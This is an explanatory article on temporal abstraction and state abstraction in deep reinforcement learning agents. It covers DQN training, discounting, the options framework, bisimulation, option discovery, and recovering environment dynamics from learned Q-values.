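# Temporal abstraction and spatio-temporal structure in deep reinforcement learning agents

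## How a deep reinforcement learning agent learns and acts

Deep reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring reward. A neural network chooses the actions or supplies the estimates used to choose them. The agent picks one action at a time, often many times a second, but its behaviour tends to fall into longer stretches, such as digging a tunnel, fetching a key or returning to the surface for air. Temporal abstraction means treating a course of action lasting many time steps as a single unit of choice, prediction or description. Spatio-temporal structure is the wider pattern of which groups of states an agent stays in, for how long, and how it moves between them. Whether trained agents represent such units internally matters to anyone trying to explain their behaviour. It also matters for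 attacking and protecting agents, because a wrong action can do far more harm at some moments than at others.

The Atari 2600 game Breakout illustrates the parts of the problem. The player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, scores points for each brick that breaks, and loses a life when the ball drops past the paddle.

### The decision problem

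A state describes the situation fully enough that knowing what happened earlier would not improve a prediction of what happens next. In Breakout, it includes the position and velocity of the ball, the position of the paddle, the remaining bricks and the lives left. An action is a move available at one time step. In Breakout, the agent can move left, move right, release the ball or do nothing. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, here the change in score. The dynamics are the probabilities that each action in each state leads to each possible next state. In Breakout, they include how the ball moves and bounces. Together, the states, actions, rewards and dynamics form a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model of a reinforcement learning problem. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

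A policy is the rule that maps what the agent observes to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The agent rarely observes the full state. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) gave their agent the screen image, the score changes, a signal at the end of the game and the list of legal actions, but no access to the emulator's internal state. Such observations can omit essential information. As Bista (2026) points out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a single Breakout frame shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so two states that call for opposite paddle moves can look identical. Mnih and colleagues formally restored the Markov condition by treating the whole history of screens and actions as the state, but in practice they fed the network the last four frames.

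### How far ahead reward counts

A policy that maximised only the next reward would play Breakout badly, since the paddle move that saves the ball comes well before the brick that the ball then breaks. Training therefore aims at the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ (between 0 and 1) once for every step of delay:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

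The discount factor γ is usually 0.99 on Atari, the value *Averaged-DQN* (2016) lists for the standard configuration. A reward 60 steps away is then multiplied by 0.99⁶⁰, or about 0.55. Small changes in γ make a large difference over such delays. The game times below assume 15 decisions a second, the rate in most Atari experiments.

| Delay of the reward | Game time | Weight at γ = 0.95 | Weight at γ = 0.99 | Weight at γ = 0.999 |
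|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 steps | 1 second | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| 60 steps | 4 seconds | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| 300 steps | 20 seconds | under 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.74 |

Suppose that aiming the ball at the edge of the wall brings ten extra bricks about 60 steps later, each worth one point. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, those bricks add about 5.5 to the expected return of that move. With γ = 0.95, they add less than 0.5, which errors in the network's estimates could easily exceed.

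*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that discounting by a factor of γ can also be interpreted as assuming a chance of 1 − γ that the interaction ends at the next step, so a γ of 0.99 corresponds to a 1% risk per step. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) accordingly puts the effective horizon at 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 steps here, or just under seven seconds of Breakout. Rewards lose value gradually rather than being cut off at the horizon, so a reward 100 steps away still keeps 37% of its value.

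### Learning from replayed experience

The Q-value, or action value, Q(s, a) is the discounted reward to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The Q-values of the best possible policy, written Q*, satisfy the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right]$$

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and 𝔼 averages over the possible rewards and next states. The value of moving left now, for example, equals the reward from this step plus the discounted value of the best action at the next step, which already includes all later rewards. An agent with correct Q-values can therefore play optimally without explicit look-ahead by taking the action with the highest Q-value at every step.

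In a small problem a program can keep a table of Q-values and correct the entries one by one. Atari has far too many possible screens for that. The deep Q-network (DQN) of Mnih and colleagues replaces the table with a convolutional network, a type suited to images, which takes in the recent frames and outputs one Q-value for each action. In its now standard form, training repeats this cycle:

1. The agent acts. With probability ε it takes a random action, so that it keeps trying moves that its current estimates would rule out. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest Q-value. The 2013 experiments lowered ε from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames.
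2. The program stores the experience in a replay memory: the frames, the action, the reward, the frames that followed, and whether the game ended.
3. After every four steps it draws 32 stored experiences at random from the memory.
4. For each one it computes a target, y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻), or simply y = r if the game ended. The symbol θ⁻ stands for the weights of the target network, an older copy of the network in training.
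5. It adjusts the current weights θ so that Q(s, a; θ) moves closer to y, which it treats as a fixed number.
6. Every 10,000 steps it copies the current weights into the target network.

In a made-up example, the network's value estimate for "left" in some state is 0.50. The stored experience has a reward of 0 for that step, and the target network's estimate for the best next action is 0.80. The target is 0 + 0.99 × 0.80 ≈ 0.79, so the update raises the 0.50 estimate slightly. If the ball had broken a brick on that step, for a reward of 1, the target would have been 1.79.

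The random draws and the older copy both keep training stable. Consecutive frames are nearly alike, and the agent's own choices determine what data it collects. If its best current action is to move left, experience from the left of the screen dominates training, and if the best action changes to moving right, the data shifts too. Replay averages over these swings by drawing at random from a long memory. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, report that performance deteriorated severely when DeepMind's researchers disabled replay. DeepMind added the older copy, called the target network, in the 2015 version of DQN. Because y comes from the network's own estimates, every update would also shift the target without this delayed copy.

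With replay, the agent learns from isolated transitions in shuffled order, and nothing in them marks where a stretch of behaviour begins or ends. The only link across time is the value of the next state, which is part of the update target. Information about a reward spreads back to earlier actions slowly, because a one-step update directly changes only the value of the action that earned the reward. The values of earlier actions change in later updates.

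Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex (2017), in *Implementing the Deep Q-Network*, show how little an action's long-term effects can change its Q-value. They rebuilt DQN and compared the Q-values of their best network with those of one that performed poorly late in training, on the same Breakout frames. When the ball was still far from the paddle, each network gave all the actions nearly equal values, yet the two networks chose different actions. When only a move to the left would save the ball, the values differed clearly. Small differences matter when the agent aims the ball, because every bounce breaks a brick whatever its direction, but the direction determines whether the ball eventually gets above the wall, where it can break many more. Tiny errors in the Q-values can therefore make the agent abandon a long-term strategy. Roderick and colleagues give this as one reason why an agent that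 averages over 400 points in Breakout may average around 200 after further training.

### Learning the policy directly

Policy-gradient methods adjust action probabilities directly instead of deriving actions from values. The network outputs a probability for each action, and training raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers the rest. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), in which one output, the actor, gives the policy and another, the critic, estimates the value of the current state. The agent plays for a few steps, adds up the discounted rewards and the critic's estimate for the state it has reached, and subtracts the critic's estimate for the state it started from. The difference, called the advantage, sets the direction and size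 of the update. A3C needs no replay memory, because many copies of the agent play in parallel and their experience is varied enough to keep training stable. PPO (proximal policy optimization), one of the most popular policy-gradient methods according to *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024), collects a batch of play with the current policy and then optimises on it. Its usual objective, from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), uses the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one and removes any incentive to push that ratio outside a narrow band around 1. In both methods an update can draw on rewards from several steps, but it still adjusts the probabilities of single actions.

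Either family can use a recurrent network, which carries internal numbers from each time step to the next and updates them as observations arrive. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (2015) tested a DQN that had a recurrent layer and received one frame at a time. On a version of Pong with a flickering screen, individual units in that layer responded to events that no single frame could reveal, such as the ball bouncing off a paddle or the agent missing the ball. A recurrent agent can in principle keep something it computed many steps earlier, whereas a standard DQN loses its calculations after each choice, leaving only their effect on the game.

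### Time structure that designers put in by hand

Some of the temporal structure in an agent's behaviour comes from its designers, as with frame stacking. The four frames in a DQN's input let the network work out the direction and speed of a ball. Roderick and colleagues note that these are the last four frames the agent received, not the last four the game produced. Because the agent receives only one in every four frames, the stack spans about a fifth of a second, which is long enough to show motion but too short to help the agent remember anything that has left the screen.

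The other main device is action repeat, in which the agent chooses an action on every fourth frame and the emulator repeats it in between. At 60 frames a second, the agent makes 15 decisions a second. Action repeat was originally meant to save computation, but it also makes later rewards count for more in training. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward four seconds away is 60 decisions ahead and keeps 0.55 of its value. If the agent chose on every frame, the same reward would be 240 decisions ahead and keep 0.09. In *An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning*, Kalyanakrishnan, Bhatt and colleagues (2021) weigh the benefit of having fewer decisions in a task against the "price of inertia", the loss from being unable to change actions during the repeat.

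The best number of frames to repeat an action differs from game to game. In Breakout, *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600* (2016) reports slightly weaker results with a repeat of 8 than with 4, and cites earlier work in which 30 was disastrous. A paddle locked into one direction for half a second will miss the ball. For Seaquest, a submarine game, *Dynamic Frame skip Deep Q Network* (2016) describes earlier experiments that got their best result with a repeat of 180 frames, or three seconds. The agent in that paper learns to choose both an action and how long to repeat it.

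Designers also decide when an episode ends. DQN training treats losing a life as the end of the game, so later rewards can't offset the loss. When Roderick and colleagues removed this rule, their agent learned more slowly in Breakout and did markedly worse in Seaquest throughout training.

### Where the longer stretches might come from

The DQN that Kumaran and Hassabis describe learned to open a tunnel at one end of the Breakout wall and send the ball in behind it, although none of these techniques specifies this strategy and training adjusts only the values or probabilities of single actions. One explanation is that the agent has an internal state that represents "digging" and shapes the moves that follow. Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) argued for a view of this kind in *Graying the black box*, claiming that DQNs form temporal abstractions, including options (extended actions with their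 own rules for starting and stopping), without being trained to.

But the structure could also lie in the environment. The ball takes a certain number of steps to cross the screen, so any competent player alternates between waiting and intercepting. A half-dug tunnel stays visible, so a rule that always aims at the deepest gap would keep returning to it without representing the tunnel as a project. The stretches might also exist only in the observer's description. Anyone can cut a recording of play into segments and name them, and the names may summarise the play well without matching anything the network computes.

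In the 2013 experiments, DQN averaged 168 points in Breakout, against 31 for an expert human player, but only 1,705 in Seaquest, against 28,010. "Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning" attributes the Seaquest gap to the need for strategies over long time scales. Both results are consistent with an agent that only reacts to the screen and with one that organises its own behaviour, so a high score does not show which kind of agent DQN is.

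Researchers have used five kinds of evidence to study the question. In theoretical work, they analyse what an agent could gain or lose by grouping steps and states. In observational studies, they look for groupings in a trained network's behaviour and in its activations, the numbers its units produce as it runs. One tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read specific information from the activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the agent may not use it. In intervention studies, researchers deliberately change the activations and check whether behaviour changes as predicted. In training comparisons, they test agents with built-in extended actions against agents without them. In attack studies, they apply adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an agent's observations or actions chosen to make it do badly, and measure how the damage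 depends on the timing of the changes.

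## Theory of grouping states and actions over time

Searching for longer units of behaviour inside a network requires a definition of such a unit. Most later work uses the definition from *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999), which calls a temporally extended action an option. The paper defines options so that an agent can value and choose them with nearly the same mathematics as single actions.

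### Options

An option has three parts, written ⟨I, π, β⟩:

- The initiation set I contains the states in which the option may start.
- The policy π chooses the actions while the option runs.
- The termination condition β gives, for each state, the probability that the option stops there.

Sutton and colleagues use opening a door as one example of an option. The option may start wherever there is a door. Its policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and the option stops once the door is open. The policy responds to the state at every step, so it can correct a slipped grip. A macro-action, which is a fixed sequence of simpler actions, would continue the turning motion even if the hand had slipped off the knob. A single action is also an option, one that always stops after one step, so an agent can use the same method to choose between single actions and longer options.

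The stopping rule of a basic option depends only on the current state, so the option cannot have a time limit. Sutton and colleagues therefore also allow semi-Markov options, whose policy and stopping rule may depend on everything that has happened since the option began.

For any MDP and any fixed set of options, an agent that runs each option to its end before picking another faces a semi-Markov decision process (SMDP), a decision problem in which one choice may last a variable number of time steps. An SMDP requires, for every state and choice, an expected reward and a joint probability distribution over where the choice leads and how long it takes. The state in which an option starts determines both, because the option's policy and stopping rule are fixed and the environment's next state depends only on the current state and action.

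The Bellman equation for options follows from splitting the return at the moment an option ends. If the option starts at time t and lasts k steps, then

$$R_t = \left(r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k-1}\right) + \gamma^k R_{t+k}$$

The bracket holds the reward that the agent collects while the option runs; call it r_o. If the agent then always picks the best option available, averaging over the possible outcomes gives

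$$Q^*_{\mathcal{O}}(s,o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_o + \gamma^{k} \max_{o'} Q^*_{\mathcal{O}}(s',o') \,\right]$$

Here s′ is the state in which the option stops, and 𝒪 is the set of the agent's options. When k = 1, this is the equation for single actions. The discount is inside the average because the option's duration can be random. At γ = 0.9, the value of s′ gets an average weight of about 0.40 if the option takes 5 or 15 steps with equal probability, but 0.35 if it always takes 10 steps. Q-learning also works with options. Each time an option ends, the agent moves its estimate Q(s, o) towards r_o + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′).

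### A corridor of 60 steps

One example is a corridor with cells numbered 0 to 60. The agent starts at cell 0, against a wall, and can step left or right. Cell 60 is the goal and has a value of 1, because any action taken there ends the episode with a reward of 1. All other rewards are 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.99.

With single steps, cell 59 is worth 0.99, cell 58 is worth 0.99², and cell 0 is worth 0.99⁶⁰, or about 0.547. The single steps can be replaced with two options that start only at multiples of ten and walk ten cells right or left. Cell 50 is then worth 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904, and cells 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0 are worth 0.818, 0.740, 0.669, 0.605 and 0.547. Cell 0 has the same value in both cases because the route is the same and the exponent counts every step. Discounting only once per option would give cell 0 a much higher value for the same walk, 0.99⁶ or about 0.941.

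The options let the agent find these values faster. Suppose a program sets every value except the goal's to zero, then updates all the cells in repeated sweeps. With single steps, correct values advance one cell per sweep and reach the start after 60 sweeps. With the options, they advance ten cells per sweep and reach it after 6.

Options also speed up exploration. Suppose an untrained agent steps left or right at random, except at cell 0, where it always steps away from the wall. From cell n, it needs an average of 60² − n² steps to reach the goal. This is because the average of (n − 1)² and (n + 1)² is n² + 1, so each random step reduces the expected number remaining by exactly one. Starting from cell 0, the agent therefore needs 3,600 steps on average. An agent that picks at random between the two options effectively walks a corridor six places long, so it needs an average of 6² = 36 choices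 of ten steps each, or 360 steps.

| | Single steps | 10-step options |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the start | 0.547 | 0.547 |
| Choices on the best route | 60 | 6 |
| Sweeps before the start has its correct value | 60 | 6 |
| Average length of a random walk to the goal | 3,600 steps | 360 steps |
| Value of the start if the agent must stop at cell 55 | 0.575 | 0 |

The last row shows the drawback of having only 10-step options. The reward is now at cell 55 and counts only if the agent stops there. An agent with single steps can earn 0.99⁵⁵, or 0.575. An agent with only the 10-step options passes through cell 55 on its way from 50 to 60 and can never stop there, however long it trains. Giving it single steps as well restores the full value. It can then reach cell 55 with five options and five single steps, and correct values reach the start after 10 sweeps rather than 55.

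Sutton and colleagues found the same pattern in a grid of four rooms joined by hallways, where a move went in the intended direction two times in three. They gave a planner eight options, each taking the agent from anywhere in a room to one of that room's two hallways. When the goal was in a hallway, planning with these options gave every cell an accurate value and produced an optimal policy after two sweeps. With single moves, most cells still had a value of zero at that point. When the goal was in the middle of a room, the hallway options alone could not fully solve the task. With both options and single moves, values spread cell by cell to the nearest hallway, then room by room, and were close to correct everywhere by the fourth sweep.

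The learning experiments showed the same pattern. Agents with hallway options reached the goal much sooner, even in their first episode, but when the goal was in the middle of a room, the agent with only hallway options did worst in the long run. Sutton and colleagues also cite work by Hauskrecht and others in which adding options slowed planning when the initial value estimates were too optimistic.

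### Stopping early and learning on the way

In call-and-return execution, the agent runs each option to its end before choosing again. This requires fewer decisions but commits the agent to a course that may stop being the best one. Sutton and colleagues instead let the agent interrupt an option. At every step, the agent compares the value of continuing the current option, Q(s, o), with the value of choosing afresh, V(s), and switches if continuing is worth less. They proved that interruption never lowers the expected return, and that it raises the return from any state where an interruption might follow. The proof begins by changing a single choice. Following the option until switching has a higher value, and then switching, does at least as well as finishing the option. The same argument applies to every later choice.

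In their navigation example, an agent crosses an open area with seven options, each of which takes it straight towards a landmark. The best route from landmark to landmark takes 600 steps. With interruption, the agent cuts corners by turning towards the next landmark before it reaches the current one, and arrives in 474 steps. The best route using single small movements takes 425. Interruption would not help the corridor agent stop at cell 55, though, because neither of its options can start there.

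The agent could even reconsider its choice of option at every step, so that no option ran for longer than one step. The options would still matter, because the agent would choose using values it had computed with them.

Call-and-return learning wastes experience as well, since a ten-step option yields one update. Intra-option learning uses every step. Whenever the agent takes an action that some option would also have taken in that state, it updates that option's value, whether or not the option is running:

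$$Q(s,o) \leftarrow Q(s,o) + \alpha\left[\, r + \gamma\, U(s',o) - Q(s,o) \,\right]$$

$$U(s',o) = (1-\beta(s'))\,Q(s',o) + \beta(s')\max_{o'} Q(s',o')$$

The step size α sets how far the estimate moves. U is the value of arriving in s′ while following the option, which continues with probability 1 − β(s′) and otherwise ends, so that the agent chooses again. Sutton and colleagues proved that the estimates converge to the correct values if the options' policies are deterministic and depend only on the current state, and if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. In the four rooms, their agent moved entirely at random, one step at a time, and learned accurate values for the hallway options without ever selecting one. An agent can therefore learn the value of a long course of action without ever executing it as a unit, which matters when researchers find such values in a trained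 network.

### Grouping states

Options shorten the agent's sequence of choices without changing the states. State abstraction, or state aggregation, instead groups states together and makes the agent treat those in the same group alike. One grouping is coarser than another if it merges all the states the other merges, and possibly more.

If a planner has correct models of its options, its plan earns the value it computed. Sutton and colleagues point out that planning over grouped states generally lacks this guarantee, even when the models are correct, because the groups may not be Markovian. The current group and action may no longer be enough to predict what comes next.

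Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026), in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, give a small example of a problem with merging states. From state 1, action a leads to state 2a and action b leads to state 2b. Taking action a in 2a leads to state 3 and gives no reward, while taking it in 2b leads to state 4 and gives a reward of 1. If 2a and 2b are merged, the result of action a in the merged state depends on what the agent did one step earlier. A program can still build a model by averaging over the merged states, but with equal weights the model predicts a reward of 0.5, which never occurs. The right weights depend on how often the agent visits each state, which changes as the agent learns.

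The missing information can lie much further back in the agent's history. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Allen, Parikh and colleagues, 2021) gives a four-state example in which the agent can repeat an action any number of times while it stays inside a merged pair of states. To predict what the other action will do, the agent has to remember where it was before the repetitions began, although it needed no memory when the states were separate and fully visible.

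The same thing happens if one cuts the corridor into blocks of ten cells. An agent walking right leaves each block exactly ten steps after entering it. A model that tracks only the current block, and weights its cells equally, gives a 10% chance of leaving at every step. The average stay is still ten steps, but planning with this model gives the first block a value of 0.561, while an agent starting at cell 0 can expect only 0.547. The error is small here, and the best move is still to go right. More generally, *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies many groupings that break the Markov condition but that an agent can treat as Markovian with little loss of performance.

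### Which states belong together

Bisimulation is the strictest of the usual criteria for grouping states. Two states are bisimilar if every action gives the same expected reward in both and the same probability of moving to each group of bisimilar states. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) illustrates this with a room of dirty dishes. Two views of the room belong in the same group if the dishes are in the same places and equally dirty, even if the wallpaper differs.

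Weaker criteria for grouping states require only that the states have the same value or the same best action. Walsh, Li and Littman set out five criteria in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* and describe what happens when a program plans or learns with the groups instead of the original states.

| States share a group if they have the same | Planning over the groups | Q-learning over the groups |
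|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions (bisimulation) | Finds an optimal policy | Finds an optimal policy |
| Action values under every policy | Finds an optimal policy | Finds an optimal policy |
| Optimal action values | Finds an optimal policy | Finds an optimal policy |
| Best action, with the same value | Finds an optimal policy | Values may not settle, but the best-looking actions are optimal |
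| Best action | Can fail | Can fail |

States with equal values can have different dynamics. With γ = 0.99, a state that gives an immediate reward of 0.99 and ends the episode has the same value as one that gives no immediate reward but leads to a reward of 1 on the next step. A criterion based on action values can merge these states, but bisimulation keeps them separate.

Walsh and colleagues use a grid world to show how the weaker criteria differ. Each state consists of a horizontal position, a vertical position, a colour and a counter. One action changes the counter at a fixed cost, and another changes the colour at a cost that depends on the current colour. Preserving all the optimal action values requires the colour, because the value of the colour-changing action depends on it even though a good agent never takes that action. Preserving the best action and its value requires only the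 two coordinates. Preserving the best action alone requires only the horizontal position, but planning with just that coordinate produces a bad policy.

This failure concerns finding a policy; storing one is easier. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that if a program first solves the full problem and then merges states with the same best action, the stored policy remains optimal. In the corridor, all 60 cells before the goal could share one group labelled "step right", but that group would be useless for working out how far away the reward is.

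*Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) suggests treating a network's internal features as a state abstraction and its remaining layers as a value estimator built on top. A network that outputs only action probabilities can merge all states that call for the same action, but a DQN must keep states with different Q-values apart to estimate those values correctly. Two states with similar activations may therefore share dynamics, values or only a best action, and the similarity alone is not enough to determine which.

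Exact criteria are also too demanding for most real problems. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) studies approximate grouping because exact matching finds nothing to merge when no two situations are quite alike. The criteria can also be relaxed by comparing states only under the policy the agent follows. According to Allen and colleagues, full bisimulation preserves distinctions that matter only to policies the agent may never use, while the policy-specific version becomes outdated whenever the policy changes. The second problem disappears once training is over, so *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) takes a fixed language-model agent and judges a grouping by whether the agent still performs its task when it receives only the abstract state.

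State groups and options can work together, since an option can naturally stop at the border of a group. *Learning Temporal Abstractions via Variational Homomorphisms in Option-Induced Abstract MDPs* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proved that a suitable simplified space of states and options preserves the optimal values of the original problem. *Realizable Abstractions* (2025) links grouped states to hierarchical learning through a condition that is easier to satisfy than bisimulation. Zahavy and colleagues also combine state groups with options in the semi-aggregated model they use to describe trained DQNs.

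The best grouping of states may change from one option to the next. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, uses "spatial abstraction" more narrowly than most, to mean an agent's ability to attend to the parts of the state that matter to its current intention. For example, an agent may need to attend to a key's colour when choosing between keys, but not while crossing a room.

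### The option discovery problem

The hallway options worked well because people who knew the layout had designed them. Sutton and colleagues also showed how an agent could learn such options itself. They assigned a value of 1 to the target hallway and 0 to every other way out of the room, and the agent learned how to reach the target using only experience from random movement. But they still had to choose the hallway as the subgoal, and they left open where subgoals should come from.

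*Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria et al., 2025) defines option discovery as the problem of constructing a set of options, each with a set of starting states, a policy and a stopping rule. The number of possible option sets is enormous, so researchers restrict the search, for example by letting every option start anywhere, giving each option its own reward, or fixing its duration. A hard limit of ten steps requires a clock, so the option no longer depends on the state alone. A 10% chance of stopping at every step gives the same average duration without a clock, but an option meant to walk ten cells would then seldom stop at the tenth.

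Klissarov and colleagues write that "it is still not clear what constitutes good structure", and the corridor example suggests why. If the agent will only ever walk to cell 60, the best option goes all the way there, and one sweep is then enough to compute the value of the starting cell. If the reward may appear at any multiple of ten, that option is nearly useless and 10-step options are good. If it may appear anywhere, the agent also needs single steps. How good an option is depends on the tasks ahead and on whether the designer cares most about exploration, final performance, computing time or reuse. Discovery algorithms are designed for different aims, such as varied behaviour, faithful reconstruction of recorded behaviour and transfer to new tasks, and options discovered for one aim may work badly for another.

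Klissarov and colleagues warn that discovering a problem's structure can take more experience and computation than solving the problem with single actions. The effort may be worthwhile over many related tasks, but an agent trained on one Atari game can benefit from it only in that game.

### Telling temporal abstraction from its neighbours

These results describe what options could do for an agent. They cannot show that a trained network has options, because single actions are always enough to represent an optimal policy. Several ordinary features of agents also produce long stretches of behaviour or otherwise resemble options.

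Action repeat is formally an option whose policy ignores the state, but the designer imposes it. A stretch of behavior can therefore be evidence of something the agent learned only if it spans several of the agent's own decisions.

A long planning horizon also differs from temporal abstraction, because an agent can take distant outcomes into account without treating any sequence of steps as a unit. With γ = 0.99, the corridor agent that moves one step at a time gives the start exactly the same value as the agent with options. A program could also look 60 single steps ahead before every move.

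Memory is more closely connected to options. Sutton and colleagues note that the options for picking up an object and for putting it down can require different actions in the same state, so an agent that runs its options to the end must keep track of which one it is following. But a recurrent network can use its memory for other purposes, and an agent without memory can choose its option again at every step, as in the extreme case of interruption. A standard DQN's lack of memory therefore does not show whether it uses temporal abstraction.

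The hardest case is a repeated one-step choice that looks like a single extended action. If an agent walks right along a 60-step corridor, its behavior fits one 60-step option, six 10-step options, or a rule that chooses each step separately. Moving the reward during the walk, in full view of the agent, could separate some of these explanations. An agent committed to a 10-step option would finish it before turning, whereas one that chooses every step could turn at once. But an agent that can interrupt its options could also turn at once. Researchers could instead bring an agent to the same state by different routes and check whether its next action differs. If it does, the agent is carrying information from the past, which might be an option in progress or a fact it saw earlier, such as which of two doors is locked.

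## What value estimates reveal about an environment's dynamics

A DQN outputs Q-values and doesn't predict the next screen. But its training ties each Q-value to the values of the states that follow, so the learned Q-values contain some information about where actions lead. If they contain enough to reconstruct the environment's dynamics, then an agent trained only for reward has, at least in that sense, learned how its environment works.

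### Different dynamics with the same values

Even an exact Q-value can be consistent with many different transition probabilities. Let a state's worth include any reward for arriving there and the discounted reward that follows, so that an action's Q-value is the average worth of the states it may lead to. Suppose an action leads to states worth 0 and 10 with probability t each, and to a state worth 5 with probability 1 − 2t. Its Q-value is 5 whether it always leads to the state worth 5 (t = 0), leads only to the other two with equal probability (t = 1/2), or has any t in between.

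Learning Q-values for a second goal can show whether the action's outcome is certain or a coin flip. Suppose that under this goal the state worth 10 keeps its value and the other two states are worth 0. The action's Q-value is then 10t, where t is the probability of reaching the state worth 10, so it is 0 if the outcome is certain and 5 if it is a coin flip.

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm et al., 2020) introduced the term value equivalence. Two models of an environment are value equivalent, with respect to a set of policies and a set of value functions, if they give the same Bellman update for every policy and function in those sets. The update is the expected reward for one step plus the discounted average value of the next state. Adding policies or functions can rule out models that were equivalent to the true one, but never adds any. In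 a finite environment, only the true model is left once there are as many independent value functions as states and as many suitably independent policies as actions. When several models remain, an agent can plan with a simpler one that is right only about what affects its values, which is the use Grimm and colleagues had in mind. But the environment's dynamics are then harder to infer from the agent, because the remaining models can differ in their dynamics.

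### Recovering the dynamics from Q-values

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, proved that a rich enough set of goals removes this obstacle. Their starting point is the Bellman equation with a goal g added:

$$Q(s,a,g) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, M(s',g), \qquad M(s',g) = r(s',g) + \gamma V(s',g)$$

M is the value of arriving in s′ under goal g. It is computed from the agent's Q-values and policy, the rewards and the discount factor, so the transition probabilities P are the only unknowns. Each goal adds one linear equation in P for every state and action.

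The proof applies to agents that observe the full state and learn Q-values for each of their goals. Recovering the dynamics also requires knowing the reward functions. The proof does not cover agents that learn no Q-values, such as standard PPO agents.

The number of goals required depends on how random the environment is. For finite environments, the following numbers suffice for almost every choice of reward functions:

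| What an action can do | Goals that suffice |
|---|---|
| Lead to one certain next state | 1 |
| Lead to any of N known states | N − 1 |
| Lead to any of N states, not known in advance | 2N − 1 |
| Lead to any state at all | As many as there are states |

The opening example has three known outcomes and needs two goals. However, "almost every" reward excludes some common ones. In a maze that rewards only reaching the exit, a cell d steps away has value γᵈ, so value doesn't distinguish cells at equal distances. Adding a small random reward to each state breaks these ties. In continuous environments with the usual reward for coming within some distance of a target, the guarantee requires targets that cover the whole state space. If the dynamics are also random, it holds only for a policy that doesn't depend on which goal is active.

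Q-values for more policies or discount factors cannot replace Q-values for more goals. Letcher and colleagues construct environments with four or more states in which the Q-values for a single reward function, under every policy and discount factor, fit more than one set of dynamics.

When these conditions hold, exactly one model satisfies the Bellman equation, and if the Q-values are exact, it is the true one. Inexact Q-values usually still pick out a single best-fitting model, but it may describe a world that does not exist. Let ε be the largest total error in the Q-values over all goals for any state and action, and m the number of actions. With deterministic dynamics, the recovered model is exactly right as long as ε is below Δ/(2(1 + γm)), where Δ is the smallest difference in worth between two states, added up over the goals. With random dynamics, the total error in the probabilities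 for any action is at most

$$\lVert M^{+} \rVert\,(1+\gamma m)\,\varepsilon$$

M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the table of worths, and its size ‖M⁺‖ is large when the goals are nearly redundant. In the example, an error of 0.05 in the second goal's Q-value shifts the estimate of t by 0.005. If the three states were instead worth 0, 5.1 and 10 under the second goal, almost the same as under the first, the same error would shift the estimate by 0.25, half its possible range.

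### P-learning and its results

The extraction method, P-learning, reverses Q-learning. Q-learning adjusts the values to fit the world, whereas P-learning freezes the values and adjusts a candidate model of the world:

1. Pick a state, an action and a goal.
2. Use the candidate model to predict the next state.
3. Add the reward for arriving there to the discounted value that the agent's network gives that state.
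4. Compare the sum with the agent's Q-value for the original state and action, and adjust the model to reduce the difference.

The method needs no recorded transitions. With too few goals, it still converges to an answer, but the part of it that the Q-values don't determine depends on the initial guess.

Letcher and colleagues first tested the idea in a four-room grid with 68 cells, solving the equations directly. With deterministic moves and slightly randomised rewards, one training goal gave a perfect model. In a windy version, where half of all moves went sideways, a policy computed entirely inside the model recovered from four goals came within about 1% of the best possible return on new goals. For this version, the researchers built in the constraint that every move ends in the same cell or an adjacent one. In a version where some cells teleported the agent to a random place in the opposite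 room, 20 goals brought the policy within about 0.1% of the best return, although the theory guarantees success only with 68.

Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, is well outside what the theory covers. The agent trained on only four goals, all fingertip positions. Its Q-values were poor, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the model recovered from them had an error of only 0.00012. One likely reason is that P-learning depends on how values at successive states relate to each other, which training fits to real transitions even where the overall level of the values is wrong. Policies computed in the model were close to optimal for three goals the agent had not trained on: a more distant fingertip position, a pair of joint angles and a target angular velocity. Across 42 network sizes, agents with higher returns yielded more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between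 return and model error.

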